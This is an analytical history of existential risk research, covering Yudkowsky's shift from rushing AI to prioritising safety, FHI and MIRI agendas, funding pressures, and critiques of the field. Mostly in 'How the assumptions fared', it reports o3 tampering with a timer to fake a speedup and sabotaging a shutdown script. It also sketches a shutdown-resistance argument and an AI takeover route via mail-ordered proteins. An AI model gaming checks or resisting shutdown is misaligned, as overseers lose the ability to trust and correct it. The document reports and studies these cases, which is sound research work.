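In late 1998 Yudkowsky told the extropians list that his main reason for haste was "to beat the nanotechnologists". He expected grey goo within a few years. He thought that trying to slow the research would only hand it to Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers. Billy Brown replied that grey goo was implausible. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so designers would advance in small steps and nobody would get far ahead of the rest. Brown also distrusted any single being with unlimited power, and thought people would fare better if many roughly equal individuals could restrain one another.

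Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and in *Re: Major Technologies*, a message from January 1999, he predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive". *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces another message from that year in which he gave humanity at most a 30% chance. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI, but expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. At best his own project might succeed in 2006, while the war might come as early as 2003. He therefore wasn't "being picky about what kind of Singularity" he would accept. By the Singularity he meant the creation of intelligence greater than human.

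Someone who believes this has little use for research on what a superintelligence would want. They would build the machine whatever the research showed, because they think the alternative is probably death.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target date of 2010 but preferred 2005. He described these dates as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not as a forecast. Under his plan, volunteers would write the core software in the open, companies would use it to make programming cheaper, and the resulting industry would supply more labour than any single project could afford. After the institute opened that July, he decided that a private team might manage alone. In October the institute guessed on its website that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It also assured readers that an AI of its design would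 be friendly to humanity.

### The belief that changed

The founders talked about friendliness from the start, but Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recalls that he didn't really believe they could fail. He had grown up thinking of the future as indestructible. He thought nanotechnology might kill everyone, but that if people survived it, superintelligence would arrive and would be too smart to go wrong. In late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, to the extent they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been fatal.

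He reasoned that very few of the goals a machine might have would leave people alive and well, so a designer who doesn't know how to aim for those few will almost certainly miss. He complained that people who wanted to go ahead anyway were in effect asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

Yudkowsky could reverse his plan to build AI quickly without becoming any less afraid of nanotechnology, because the decision also depended on how likely the AI was to be safe. Suppose people have a 30% chance of surviving nanotechnology unaided, and a hastily built AI would remove that danger if the AI itself turned out to be safe. Someone who gives the AI a 95% chance of being safe should build it at once, but someone who gives it a 1% chance should not. Yudkowsky put off writing code until he knew how to make an AI safe, although he thought AGI researchers had little respect for anyone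 who admitted to not being ready.

He wrote the essay from memory six years later, as part of a series on rationality. His messages from 1998 to 2000 confirm his earlier beliefs, but only his memory supports the date and suddenness of the change.

One reader of the essay asked whether the discovery had made Yudkowsky reconsider AI as the best route to greater intelligence. The reader quoted a December 2002 message in which Yudkowsky said he would be happy to see organisations enhance human intelligence instead, and would share his ideas with anyone who could spend at least $100 million a year. Nobody was offering that much, and computers kept getting faster, so he stayed with AI, partly because a small group could afford to work on it.

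Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, raised a different difficulty. He thought anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so if a team insisted on solving it first, another team would probably build AGI before them. Another reader answered that there is no point in building AGI sooner unless you know your plan leads to a good outcome.

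### The case in 2008

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, Yudkowsky turned his change of mind into an argument about priorities. He thought people mistakenly pictured an AI as a kind of person, who would need a motive such as hatred to attack them. Like Bostrom, he expected that a badly chosen goal would be enough to make an AI dangerous.

He also argued that an AI might become powerful suddenly, and compared it to the first nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, each fission sets off *k* others on average. If *k* is below 1, a single fission leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *k*) fissions, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *k* passes 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. If each improvement an AI makes to itself similarly leads to *k* more, its progress could be unimpressive for years and then explode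 with little warning.

Such a machine would still need some way to act on the world. Yudkowsky imagined it designing proteins, ordering the DNA for them from online laboratories, and persuading somebody to mix the products to make a first generation of nanomachines. This might take a week, a very long time for a machine that thinks much faster than a brain. He had earlier wanted to build AI quickly because of nanotechnology, and now he thought a badly designed AI might use it to kill everyone.

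He had practical reasons for starting work early and in a small group. Engineers couldn't invent friendliness at the last moment and add it to a finished design. Banning a technology requires cooperation from nearly everyone, and slowing one down requires it from most people, but one talented and well-funded team can sometimes solve a particular technical problem.

The argument depends heavily on one project making a sudden leap. Hanson, who debated this with him on *Overcoming Bias* the same year, expected improvements to come from many sources and spread through the economy, much as Brown had expected of nanotechnology. If Hanson was right, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes, and a complete theory of friendliness would be less urgent.

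### Ranking AI against other risks

In April 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on LessWrong, asked why the Singularity Institute paid so much more attention to self-improving AI than to other dangers. His post, *Against "AI risk"*, listed biological and nanotechnological disasters, destructive war, the spread of bad values, and two ways a future of emulated people might go wrong. He objected that by calling a series of essays on strategy "AI Risk and Opportunity", Muehlhauser had assumed AI was the right subject before beginning the analysis.

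Carl Shulman, who had studied biological risk, replied that it was a smaller existential risk than AI and "nowhere near as neglected". Governments and Bill Gates paid attention to it. Shulman also expected small outbreaks to come first and prompt people to prepare for larger ones.

He also argued that someone who cares mainly about extinction can do more by working on AI, because ordinary funders will spend heavily on biology for their own reasons. A biological disaster is much more likely to kill millions than to kill everyone, whereas he thought the two probabilities were close for AI. Most people are about as willing to act against a catastrophe as against extinction, so they will fund work on biology, and some of that money will also reduce the risk of extinction.

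Shulman had also read the work of the Foresight Institute and CRN on nanotechnology. He wasn't impressed by the size of the existential risk, and he saw no distinctive way for a small effort to make a large difference. A participant in *Against "AI risk"*, apparently Shulman, reported spending 50 to 300 hours on the topic before the returns diminished. Shulman acknowledged that colleagues disagreed, and wrote that Yudkowsky often said he would switch to nanotechnology if he learned that AI was impossible.

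Part of Shulman's case depended on a broad definition of AI. He included emulated people, and suggested that changes in the values of their successors were also an AI risk, so three of Wei Dai's examples fell wholly or partly within the subject. Wei Dai answered that the institute's publications mostly described one scenario, in which a program built from scratch quickly destroys civilisation. The broad definition raises the stakes of AI, but a fair measure of neglect must then also count everyone who studies emulation or the future of human values. Leaving them out would overstate AI's priority.

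Another participant questioned whether anyone could do useful work on AI risk yet, and predicted that Gates would take it up "when it becomes clear what to do about it". Karnofsky (2012) made a similar point a few weeks later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute held that somebody had to develop a theory of friendliness before the first powerful AGI was built. Karnofsky wrote that this argument had always seemed to him to skip important steps. He suggested that advanced AI might work as a tool, like a program that displays the best route on a map and leaves the driving to the user. If so, a theory of how to give an independent agent the right goals might be unnecessary.

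### Twenty-five open questions

Muehlhauser (2012) was less certain about the subject than the title of his series, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, implied. One of the 25 strategy questions he listed, in no particular order, was how AI risk compares with other existential risks. He asked readers which three to five questions would be easiest to make progress on, which CRN never asked about its thirty studies.

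He asked which methods can predict technological development because no reliable long-term method existed, but nobody had examined all the candidates. Researchers might study past predictions and find that certain kinds of people or circumstances produced better ones. Historical records already contained much of the evidence, and a good answer would also have helped with almost every other priority, including CRN's.

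Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how quickly an AI would improve itself once it began, and how much that would depend on slow experiments in the real world. If the change takes decades, people can fix problems as they appear, but if it takes days, they need a solution beforehand. Both sides cited human evolution, the improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs, but interpreted them differently. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side state precisely what return it expected from investing in more intelligence, so that historical evidence could rule out some of the possibilities.

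The list included a question about how to answer strategic questions. Wei Dai had suggested separating the people who have new insights from those who keep track of the overall plan. Someone who does both may give too much weight to their own ideas.

One reply to *AI Risk & Opportunity* said that creating Friendly AI was so hard that nobody should try without greater-than-human intelligence or far more time. Another reader asked what the alternative was, such as work on enhancing intelligence, since it made little sense to call the effort not worth trying without one.

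### The chapter that became a book

FHI's members had discussed AI for years and considered it one of the most worrying risks, but it wasn't a core part of their academic research. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk. Sandberg recalls that the chapter on AI was soon "getting out of hand", because the subject turned out to be much deeper and wider than Bostrom had expected. The chapter grew into a long research project and eventually into *Superintelligence*.

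FHI shifted its focus to AI as Bostrom's book did. In January 2011 it held its first conference explicitly about AI, where participants received an early manuscript of the book and Demis Hassabis spoke on behalf of the newly founded DeepMind. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical researchers on AI safety. A study group discussed Bostrom's drafts, and its members wrote papers of their own. In December 2012 FHI held a second conference alongside the annual meeting of AGI researchers.

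Participants in FHI's 2008 survey had given AI and nanotechnology weapons the same median chance of causing extinction, 5%, so the probability estimates did not require making AI the main subject. Bostrom turned to AI after finding that he had a great deal to say about it. For a philosopher, that is good evidence that a subject's questions can be answered, or at least that analysis can find new ones, but it isn't evidence that the danger is greater.

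Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who worked at FHI, has noticed that the existential risk community worries most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. He suggests that people who first hear of a possible threat to human survival might reasonably put the chance of disaster at around 10%. If a full analysis could determine whether the threat was real, they should expect it to rule out disaster nine times out of ten. Researchers therefore stop worrying about most of the risks they manage to analyse. Freitas's calculations eased worry about grey goo in roughly this way, but in 2009 nobody could calculate what a superintelligence would do. The concern about AI wasn't necessarily mistaken, since a 10% risk remains just as large when nobody can resolve it, but some of AI's rise in the rankings may reflect how hard the risk is to analyse.

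### A dispute about which risks to study

On 16 January 2014 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to find out why they disagreed about existential risk. The transcript, *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, begins with the scope of the subject. Karnofsky wanted to study all global catastrophic risks. He thought people could only guess which disasters could end humanity's prospects, because the rapid growth of the last few centuries was unusual, nobody fully understood its causes, and a severe enough shock might end it for good. Muehlhauser told him that GiveWell was spending its time on catastrophes that "knowably don't matter" for most of the future's value.

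How risks rank can depend heavily on whether civilisation would recover, as an invented example shows. Suppose climate change has a 10% chance of causing a global collapse, and AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster of similar size. If civilisation fails to recover from 2% of climate collapses and 90% of AI disasters, the chance of permanent loss is 0.2% from climate change and 4.5% from AI, so AI is more than 20 times as important. If civilisation instead fails to recover from half of climate collapses, the chance of permanent loss from climate change is 5%, and it slightly outranks AI.

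Shulman had argued in the 2012 thread that recovery was very likely, because survivors could take metals from ruined cities and replace fossil fuels with wood and water power. Others replied that electricity grids are hard to run without an advanced economy and asked for evidence that experts agreed with him. Yudkowsky also expected recovery, though he hadn't studied it closely.

Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky agreed about more than they had expected. Karnofsky complained that people kept sending him Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* as proof that existential risk was the best cause, although the paper doesn't consider whether the cause is neglected. Muehlhauser said that neglect was a large part of his reason for working on it. Yudkowsky accepted that every cause has a point at which the next dollar does more good elsewhere, and guessed that AI safety research would reach that point at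 roughly $10 million a year. He and Karnofsky rejected the argument that anyone who is unsure about a disaster must give it at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI disaster above 50%, so he didn't need to rely on a small probability.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about how well anyone can foresee the future. Karnofsky thought people had mostly made progress by doing obvious good without knowing where it would lead, and that detailed visions of the future had a poor record. Yudkowsky expected any very good or very bad future to come about through something unlike the present economy, such as self-improving AI.

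They therefore also disagreed about economic growth. Karnofsky was confident that faster growth was good overall, because a richer world deals with dangers better. Muehlhauser feared it would speed up AGI development more than friendliness research, because many teams can work on AGI at once, while each step in friendliness research has to wait for the one before.

Yudkowsky once asked whether the whole disagreement came from their different expectations of how AI would turn out, and Karnofsky thought it possible. By 2022 Karnofsky considered AI the most important cause. His beliefs about AI therefore seem to have mattered more to his priorities than the choice between two definitions of risk.

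### Two kinds of technical problem

After the Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013, it turned mainly to technical research. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out its first agenda, Agent Foundations, in 2014. Open Philanthropy describes this agenda as "highly theoretical". They reasoned that with unlimited computing power, a programmer could write a perfect chess program that searched every possible continuation, but nobody could write a program that would reliably pursue a useful goal in the real world. They took this to mean that some basic theory was missing.

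One research problem was how an AI could trust an improved version of itself. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove an action safe, and is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule from the same axioms. If *P* is the statement that some future action is safe, the AI must prove "if the successor can prove *P*, then *P* is true" before it can approve the successor. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the AI can prove this only if it can already prove *P* itself. It would therefore have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building one. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last.

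Another problem was how to build a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off. A machine that maximises some goal will usually achieve less of that goal if it is shut down, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. If its designers reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to make somebody switch it off.

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning, to run alongside the first. Jessica Taylor and three colleagues asked what could go wrong if advanced AI resembled the systems of that time, which learned from data. One problem was how people can supervise a system more skilled than they are. For example, a reader who rewards a machine for writing original stories may not notice that it has copied one.

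In June of the same year Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They illustrated the problems with a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover its cameras so that it saw no mess. They also asked how the robot could learn without dangerous experiments, how people could supervise it if they had time for only a few checks, and how it would cope in unfamiliar surroundings.

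MIRI's theorists assumed that they could develop a general theory of agents before AGI existed, and that the theory would apply however engineers built AGI. Researchers working on the machine-learning problems assumed that AGI would grow out of existing methods, so they could already study small versions of its failures. They could also run experiments and quickly learn when an idea didn't work.

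### How the assumptions fared

The assumption about machine learning has held. The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are large neural networks, which companies train mostly on human writing and then adjust by rewarding good performance. The Singularity Institute expected otherwise in 2000, when it denied that general intelligence would appear if researchers "simply add enough data or computing power". Engineers don't write the networks' goals as formulas and understand only part of how the networks work, so a theory about agents with precisely stated goals is hard to apply to them.

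Cheating of the kind Amodei and colleagues described has occurred. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with the timer instead. METR asked the model ten times whether the user had wanted this, and it answered no every time. A model trained on human writing can correctly identify what a user wants and still cheat, whereas the cleaning robot example suggests a machine that lacks this information.

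The problem of switching a machine off has also appeared in experiments. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rewards for completing tasks during training might explain this, so it isn't good evidence of a wish to survive. But MIRI had wanted to prevent this sort of behaviour, and its question about shutdown was useful even though companies rely on training and monitoring and make little use of MIRI's mathematics.

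Karnofsky's idea that advanced AI might remain a tool has held up less well. Companies now sell systems that browse the web, write and run programs, and take many steps without a user's approval, because customers want work done as well as advice.

MIRI now says that its efforts failed and that researchers are not on track to solve the problem before companies build AI smarter than people. It wants all AI development to stop until someone solves it, which is nearly the opposite of what its founders wanted in 2000. MIRI has long been more pessimistic than most of the field, so its opinion is weak evidence about other groups' prospects. Its judgment of its own research is more credible because it had every reason to defend that work.

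Legg's 2008 warning looks correct in hindsight. Researchers who worked without a concrete design missed important features of the systems that arrived, and powerful AI is coming sooner than a way to make it safe. But his critic's reply is still valid, because building the systems faster would not have made them safer.

MIRI's theorists can argue that they chose the right problem and ran out of time. If nobody can make a superintelligence safe without a theory of agents, the theory is still needed, and the success of neural networks has made the situation worse. One question on Muehlhauser's list was which problems people could leave to an AI, and AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. But a system needs an exact statement to prove, and much of the difficulty in Agent Foundations was finding one.

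Researchers who were right that AI mattered still had to choose which of these problems to work on. In 2014 two people could agree that AGI was the greatest danger, yet one could spend years on the consequences of Löb's theorem while the other studied how to supervise neural networks. The better choice depended largely on how engineers would build AGI, which researchers could not determine from the size of the future or the neglect of the subject. They already had some evidence about how it would be built, since neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests in 2012.

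Some of Muehlhauser's questions depended much less on the design of the machines. He asked how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, and how safety researchers should deal with governments and companies. On the second question, he suggested looking for lessons in Drexler's dealings with the US government over nanotechnology. A historian could have studied those dealings whatever kind of AI came next.

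## How money, academic norms and shared outlook shaped the choices

FHI's first large subject was the ethics of human enhancement, which the European Union was willing to fund. Sandberg recalls that during the EU-funded ENHANCE project (2006 to 2008), the institute tried to produce the "deliverables" the grant required while protecting some time for the questions its members really cared about. They needed to protect that time because they hadn't chosen every topic by its stakes, neglect and answerability.

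### Who paid

According to Sandberg's breakdown, FHI received about 60% of its funding from the Oxford Martin School between 2005 and 2016, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin, and 20% from private donors. The breakdown doesn't list the EU money, so it probably understates how much the institute relied on academic grants.

The Martin School wanted much the same things as FHI. Its benefactor, James Martin, saw this as a "make or break century", and the School expected its researchers to explain how their work could change the world. The School's second large grant, £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, paid for research on long-range technological change. FHI would probably have chosen that subject anyway, so the grant is poor evidence on whether funders steered the agenda.

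Amlin is a clearer case, because the company brought its own question. Insurers rely on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether flaws in those models could endanger the whole industry at once, in a crisis like the 2007–8 financial crisis. The collaboration lasted from 2013 to 2016 and produced a scoring system for this kind of risk. The question was answerable, but a wave of insurance failures wouldn't end humanity. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

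FHI also needed papers that other academics would recognise. Its few early researchers felt strong pressure to write them, sometimes on less relevant subjects, and outside faculty members sat on the panels that appointed new staff. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg thinks a fair amount of this work may have served the grants more than the institute's aims. In a footnote he quotes an online comment from FHI complaining that "we have to chase academic funding pots" and that this forces the institute to do less relevant work. The comment was partly an appeal to private donors, so its author had a motive for blaming the grants. But Sandberg gives the same account, and he was writing after FHI had closed and no longer needed donors.

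Funding may also help explain why FHI gave up enhancement. Its members said that the topic's likely impact had come to look small. They began to wind the work down around 2010, about two years after the EU grant ended. Both explanations fit the dates, and both may be true.

After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, funding became much easier to find. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg writes that generous, unrestricted funding from a foundation that shared FHI's mission let the institute expand wherever it thought it could make the most difference. But a foundation can influence what gets studied without giving instructions, by funding an institute that already agrees with it. FHI made a similar choice in 2018, when it began offering scholarships to Oxford doctoral students whose work was close to its core subjects.

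By that time, university rules limited FHI more than money did. The philosophy faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later froze hiring altogether, so much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. The AI governance group, by then FHI's largest team, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the restrictions.

### Status, importance or interest

Many researchers stop choosing their own topics long before they apply for a large grant. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg said that he had spent several years on memory research because of a deal between his professor and an institute. He warned students against simply inheriting a supervisor's agenda, since a narrow specialism produces great papers but probably won't solve an important problem. Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, tells a similar story about the biologist Brandon Ogbunu, who visited graduate schools in 2003. Ogbunu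 recalls that a prospective adviser mapped out ten years of his life, telling him to pick a family of viruses, then a related family, and then apply for money to start a laboratory.

Robin Hanson has complained that intellectuals seldom ask whether the questions they work on matter. One reader replied that people choose research topics for status, importance or personal interest, and that most choose for status. The reader thought Hanson followed his interests, because he seldom defended the importance of his research and had chosen to write a book about emulated people instead of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Hanson answered that his topics were very important and that he did see them that way.

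His answer doesn't settle the matter, because someone who chose a topic out of interest would probably come to believe it was important. Hanson himself distrusts people's accounts of their motives. He said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that we like to describe conversation as a way to exchange information, but that it is more plausibly a way to show off our tools and skills. If he is right, a researcher's own explanation of a choice is weak evidence.

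Researchers' motives are also mixed. Hyams (2022), in *Global catastrophic risk and the drivers of scientist attitudes towards policy*, analysed long interviews with leading AI and biotechnology researchers. Many of them highly valued interesting research for its own sake, but career incentives and moral considerations also affected what they did.

A topic can be important, interesting and prestigious at once, so researchers' motives are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. A researcher who cares most about importance would probably leave a fashionable topic after hearing a good argument that it matters little. Someone who wants status would probably stay until colleagues lose interest, and someone who needs money would leave when the grant ends. Someone fascinated by the topic may continue regardless.

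By this test, academic status is a poor explanation for FHI's choices. The institute left enhancement while the topic was still popular, and Sandberg remembers that people once sneered at many of its other topics. But people can also seek status within a small group, and a clever post about uploading could win plenty of admiration on the extropians list. Personal interest explains some of the rest. Sandberg wrote his doctorate on computer models of human memory, so whole brain emulation suited his training, and he kept publishing on the ethics of neuroscience after FHI had moved away from it.

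To provide better evidence, researchers could write down which topic they would choose if every option paid the same, and what finding would make them abandon that topic, before they learn which grants they have won. A funder could also give unrestricted money by lottery to some of its qualified applicants. If the winners soon changed topics and the losers didn't, lack of money had been limiting the winners' choice of topic.

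### Incentives that narrow a young field

The philosopher Adrian Currie worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened in Cambridge in 2012 as a sister organisation to FHI. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, he argues that ordinary scientific careers discourage the exploration that existential risk research needs. He distinguishes cold searches, in which people methodically check possibilities close to what they already believe, from hot searches, in which they jump to distant possibilities, including some they would have expected to fail.

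Currie gives several reasons why scientists mostly search cold. Other scientists review their grant applications, so a proposal has to please people who accept the standard theories. Funders want explicit goals in advance, which makes open-ended work hard to fund. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea also puts the staff's careers at risk. Only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, so few can risk working on an idea that might fail. Currie also uses the philosopher Huw Price's idea of a reputation trap, in which respectable scientists can lose their reputations merely by considering a radical idea with an open mind.

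Cold searching works well when researchers know roughly where the answer lies, but for existential risk they usually don't. The events are unprecedented and involve many interacting systems, and nobody knows whether the list of dangers is complete. Currie concludes that existential risk researchers should use many disciplines and methods and be willing to speculate.

He admits that his argument is informal and has exceptions. He also points out that his definition of creativity doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. A group that chose its questions at random would explore widely but waste most of its time.

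FHI looks like an exception to Currie's argument, since its founders set out to shield researchers from ordinary academic pressure. But his distinction between individuals and groups suggests that bold researchers who share the same assumptions may still arrive at the same few ideas, while even cautious ones may explore more together than any would alone if their assumptions are very different. Currie also describes models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which a group can explore more when its members see fewer of one another's results. The early existential risk groups read the same mailing list, attended the same meetings and later hired one another's members, so removing academic pressure may not have widened their search very much.

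Currie suggests possible remedies, including grants for exploratory research and journals that publish any methodologically sound result. He hasn't shown that they would work for existential risk, and he notes that such experiments put individual scientists' livelihoods at risk.

### Slow dangers and sudden ones

Beard and Torres divide the history of existential risk research up to 2020 into three overlapping waves. The first researchers were mostly transhumanists who wanted humanity to have an enormous, technologically advanced future, and they concentrated on a few technologies that could create or prevent that future. Effective altruists then brought money, new people and an explicit method for comparing causes. More recently, researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy have paid more attention to how societies fail. Beard and Torres add that many individuals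 have moved between these approaches without noticing any great change of mind.

Early researchers usually sorted risks by cause, such as an asteroid or an engineered virus, and traced the steps from there to extinction. This works for an asteroid, but less well when several moderate problems make one another worse. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, three scholars of disaster law and policy, therefore separate the hazard from the vulnerability that makes it deadly and the exposure that connects them. In a volcanic disaster, the eruption is the hazard, worldwide crop failure is the vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight is the exposure. A small shock can destroy a society that is vulnerable enough, but researchers who ask only which hazards could kill everyone will not study that society's weaknesses.

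In the recorded talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), the lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann offers an explanation for what the field left out. Kuhlemann calls a risk "sexy" if it would strike suddenly, comes from technology and belongs neatly to a known discipline. An AI takeover and an engineered pandemic are examples, and thinking about them flatters our idea of human ingenuity. "Unsexy" risks such as soil erosion, water shortages and overpopulation build up slowly, cross many disciplines and come from ordinary behaviour like having children and earning a living. People get used to each small loss, so they don't notice the total. According to Kuhlemann, sexy risks get more resources and air time, although some unsexy ones may be far more urgent.

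This is largely right as a description of FHI's early agenda. It is more doubtful that the dramatic risks crowd out the slow ones, because the existential risk groups were tiny and thousands of scientists elsewhere study soil, water and climate. In *Catastrophes of the 21st Century*, Roger Pielke describes comparing the number of papers published in 2015 on climate change with the numbers on asteroid impacts, pandemics, supervolcanoes and the discovery of extraterrestrial life. He agrees with Bostrom that academics have paid too little attention to extraordinary risks, and suggests this may have contributed to American presidents' neglect of pandemics before Covid. A small group that looks for neglected questions has a good reason to leave climate change to others.

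Kuhlemann also disagrees more deeply with the early researchers about why a catastrophe would be bad. If it would be bad because it harms living people, and not because future generations would be lost, then a disaster that kills half of humanity is about half as bad as extinction. Slow problems that would probably stop short of extinction then become higher priorities. This reasoning is valid, but FHI's members mostly didn't accept its premise. Kuhlemann has campaigned on population issues, so one could question this critic's motives too, but motives don't refute either side's argument.

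Beard and Torres describe a way of judging a danger's importance by how many people and generations it affects, how soon it will arrive, and whether civilisation can avoid facing it. This would also favour slow problems. By these criteria, climate change outranks self-replicating nanobots because it is already happening. But ranking by arrival date can be a mistake when preparation takes a long time. If preparation takes twenty years, as Treder guessed for molecular manufacturing, a danger twenty years away needs attention now. The ranking can also change quickly. AI looked much more distant in 2020 than it does today.

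Price (2023), a former academic director of the Cambridge centre, answered the complaint that people worried about AI obsess over one catastrophe and ignore many others. He called an editorial in *Nature* irresponsible for a journal with so much influence on science policy. Nathaniel Cooke, by contrast, argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that effective altruists and forecasters still think about risk in idiosyncratic ways and overlook what safety scientists and disaster researchers have learned.

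Part of the field has moved towards the critics. Bostrom's 2019 paper on vulnerable civilisations includes a case in which many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, covers climate change and societal collapse as well as existential risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh was once FHI's administrator and became the Cambridge centre's founding executive director.

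### Whose values decide

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field while working in it, at FHI and the Cambridge centre. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that the field's most influential writers define existential risk by values that few people hold. They call this the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that the best choice in some situations is the one with the best effects on the far future.

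Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys to support the claim that utilitarian and transhumanist values are rare. In one, 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In the other, a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Under Bostrom's definition, a peaceful and equal society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put it in the same category as extinction by nuclear war.

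They also point to the field's donors. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, and Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, about twice the $99 million it had given for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Not all of the AI money concerned existential risk.

These large grants can't explain why FHI turned to AI, because the institute was already moving towards it in 2011, several years before receiving them. At most, the donors expanded work that researchers had already chosen. The Singularity Institute, by contrast, depended from its early years on a few donors who shared its concerns, and it could never have survived on academic grants.

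In a revised version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the field's method favours speculative dangers. Plentiful data on climate change limit the stories researchers can tell about it, but nobody has data on a superintelligence, so nobody can rule out a story in which it kills everyone. The argument has merit and resembles Garfinkel's observation that people stop worrying about the risks they manage to analyse. It is weaker now than when Cremer and Kemp first made it, because researchers have since seen AI systems cheat on tasks and sabotage a shutdown script, although those experiments fall far short of showing that AI could cause extinction.

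Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of extinction and the question of what makes a good society. They also want many more people to help decide which risks are worth taking. They accept that risk analysis will always involve some values, and that an unpopular moral view may be correct. But the public may be better at judging which risks are acceptable than at finding risks nobody has noticed. In 2002, for example, most voters had never heard of molecular manufacturing or superintelligence, so they would probably not have voted to study either.

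Their criticism also applies unequally to the three technologies. A weapon made by nanofactories or a hostile AI could kill people who are alive now, so almost anyone has a reason to want research on them. The risk writer Matt Boyd mentions another reason, that people contribute small parts to projects lasting many generations, which doesn't require adding up future lives. Shared values explain more of the interest in whole brain emulation. The 2008 roadmap mentions backup copies of people as one attraction, which appeals strongly to transhumanists but hardly at all to many others.

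Gleiberman (2023) makes a harsher accusation in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper that calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Gleiberman argues that transhumanists began to talk about safety because it made their favourite technologies respectable, and that technology billionaires paid for the work because it suited their investments. Many of the topics that effective altruists fund do appear in transhumanist writing from the 1990s. Gleiberman also cites a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes suggested that transhumanism would win more support by concentrating on safety.

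But Hughes's advice doesn't show that other people's fears were insincere. Yudkowsky gave up a plan to build AI as fast as possible, though it was the whole purpose of his institute, and it would be odd to do that for appearances. MIRI now wants an international halt to developing the most advanced AI systems, which would badly hurt investors in the companies that build them. Gleiberman's explanation may fit some donors better than it fits these researchers.

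### Experts who chose their own subject

The choice of question also affects what experts appear to believe. People who already think a risk is large are more likely to spend their careers studying it, so a survey of specialists is likely to overrepresent that view compared with a survey of everyone who could have understood the evidence.

Suppose 1,000 scientists know the same facts about some danger. Most think it has a 1% chance of causing extinction, but a few think the chance is much higher. The higher a scientist's estimate, the more likely they are to specialize in studying the danger.

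| Estimated chance of extinction | Scientists | Share who join the field | Number in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 90 | 20% | 18 |
| 50% | 10 | 80% | 8 |

Among all 1,000, the average estimate is 2.3% and the median is 1%. Among the 35 who join the field, the average is 17% and the median is 10%. The average is about seven times as high among those who join, even though nobody has lied, miscalculated or learned anything new. A bigger survey wouldn't correct this, because 3,500 specialists recruited the same way would give the same average.

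The difference can grow when people leave. If the nine who say 1% later move to something they consider more important, the average rises to 22%. Others may stay but keep quiet, and Beard and Torres suggest that some researchers may have held back criticism for fear of losing funders. If policymakers then treat the field's estimate as independent evidence, they may give the field more money, and more people who already agree with the estimate will join.

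FHI's 2008 survey included specialists in asteroids and weapons, who could judge nanotechnology and AI as outsiders. That reduces the problem, but all the participants had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. Experts' backgrounds also affect which dangers they think of. *What could go wrong?*, an essay that collects lists of possible catastrophes, finds that different groups of researchers sometimes focus on quite different events.

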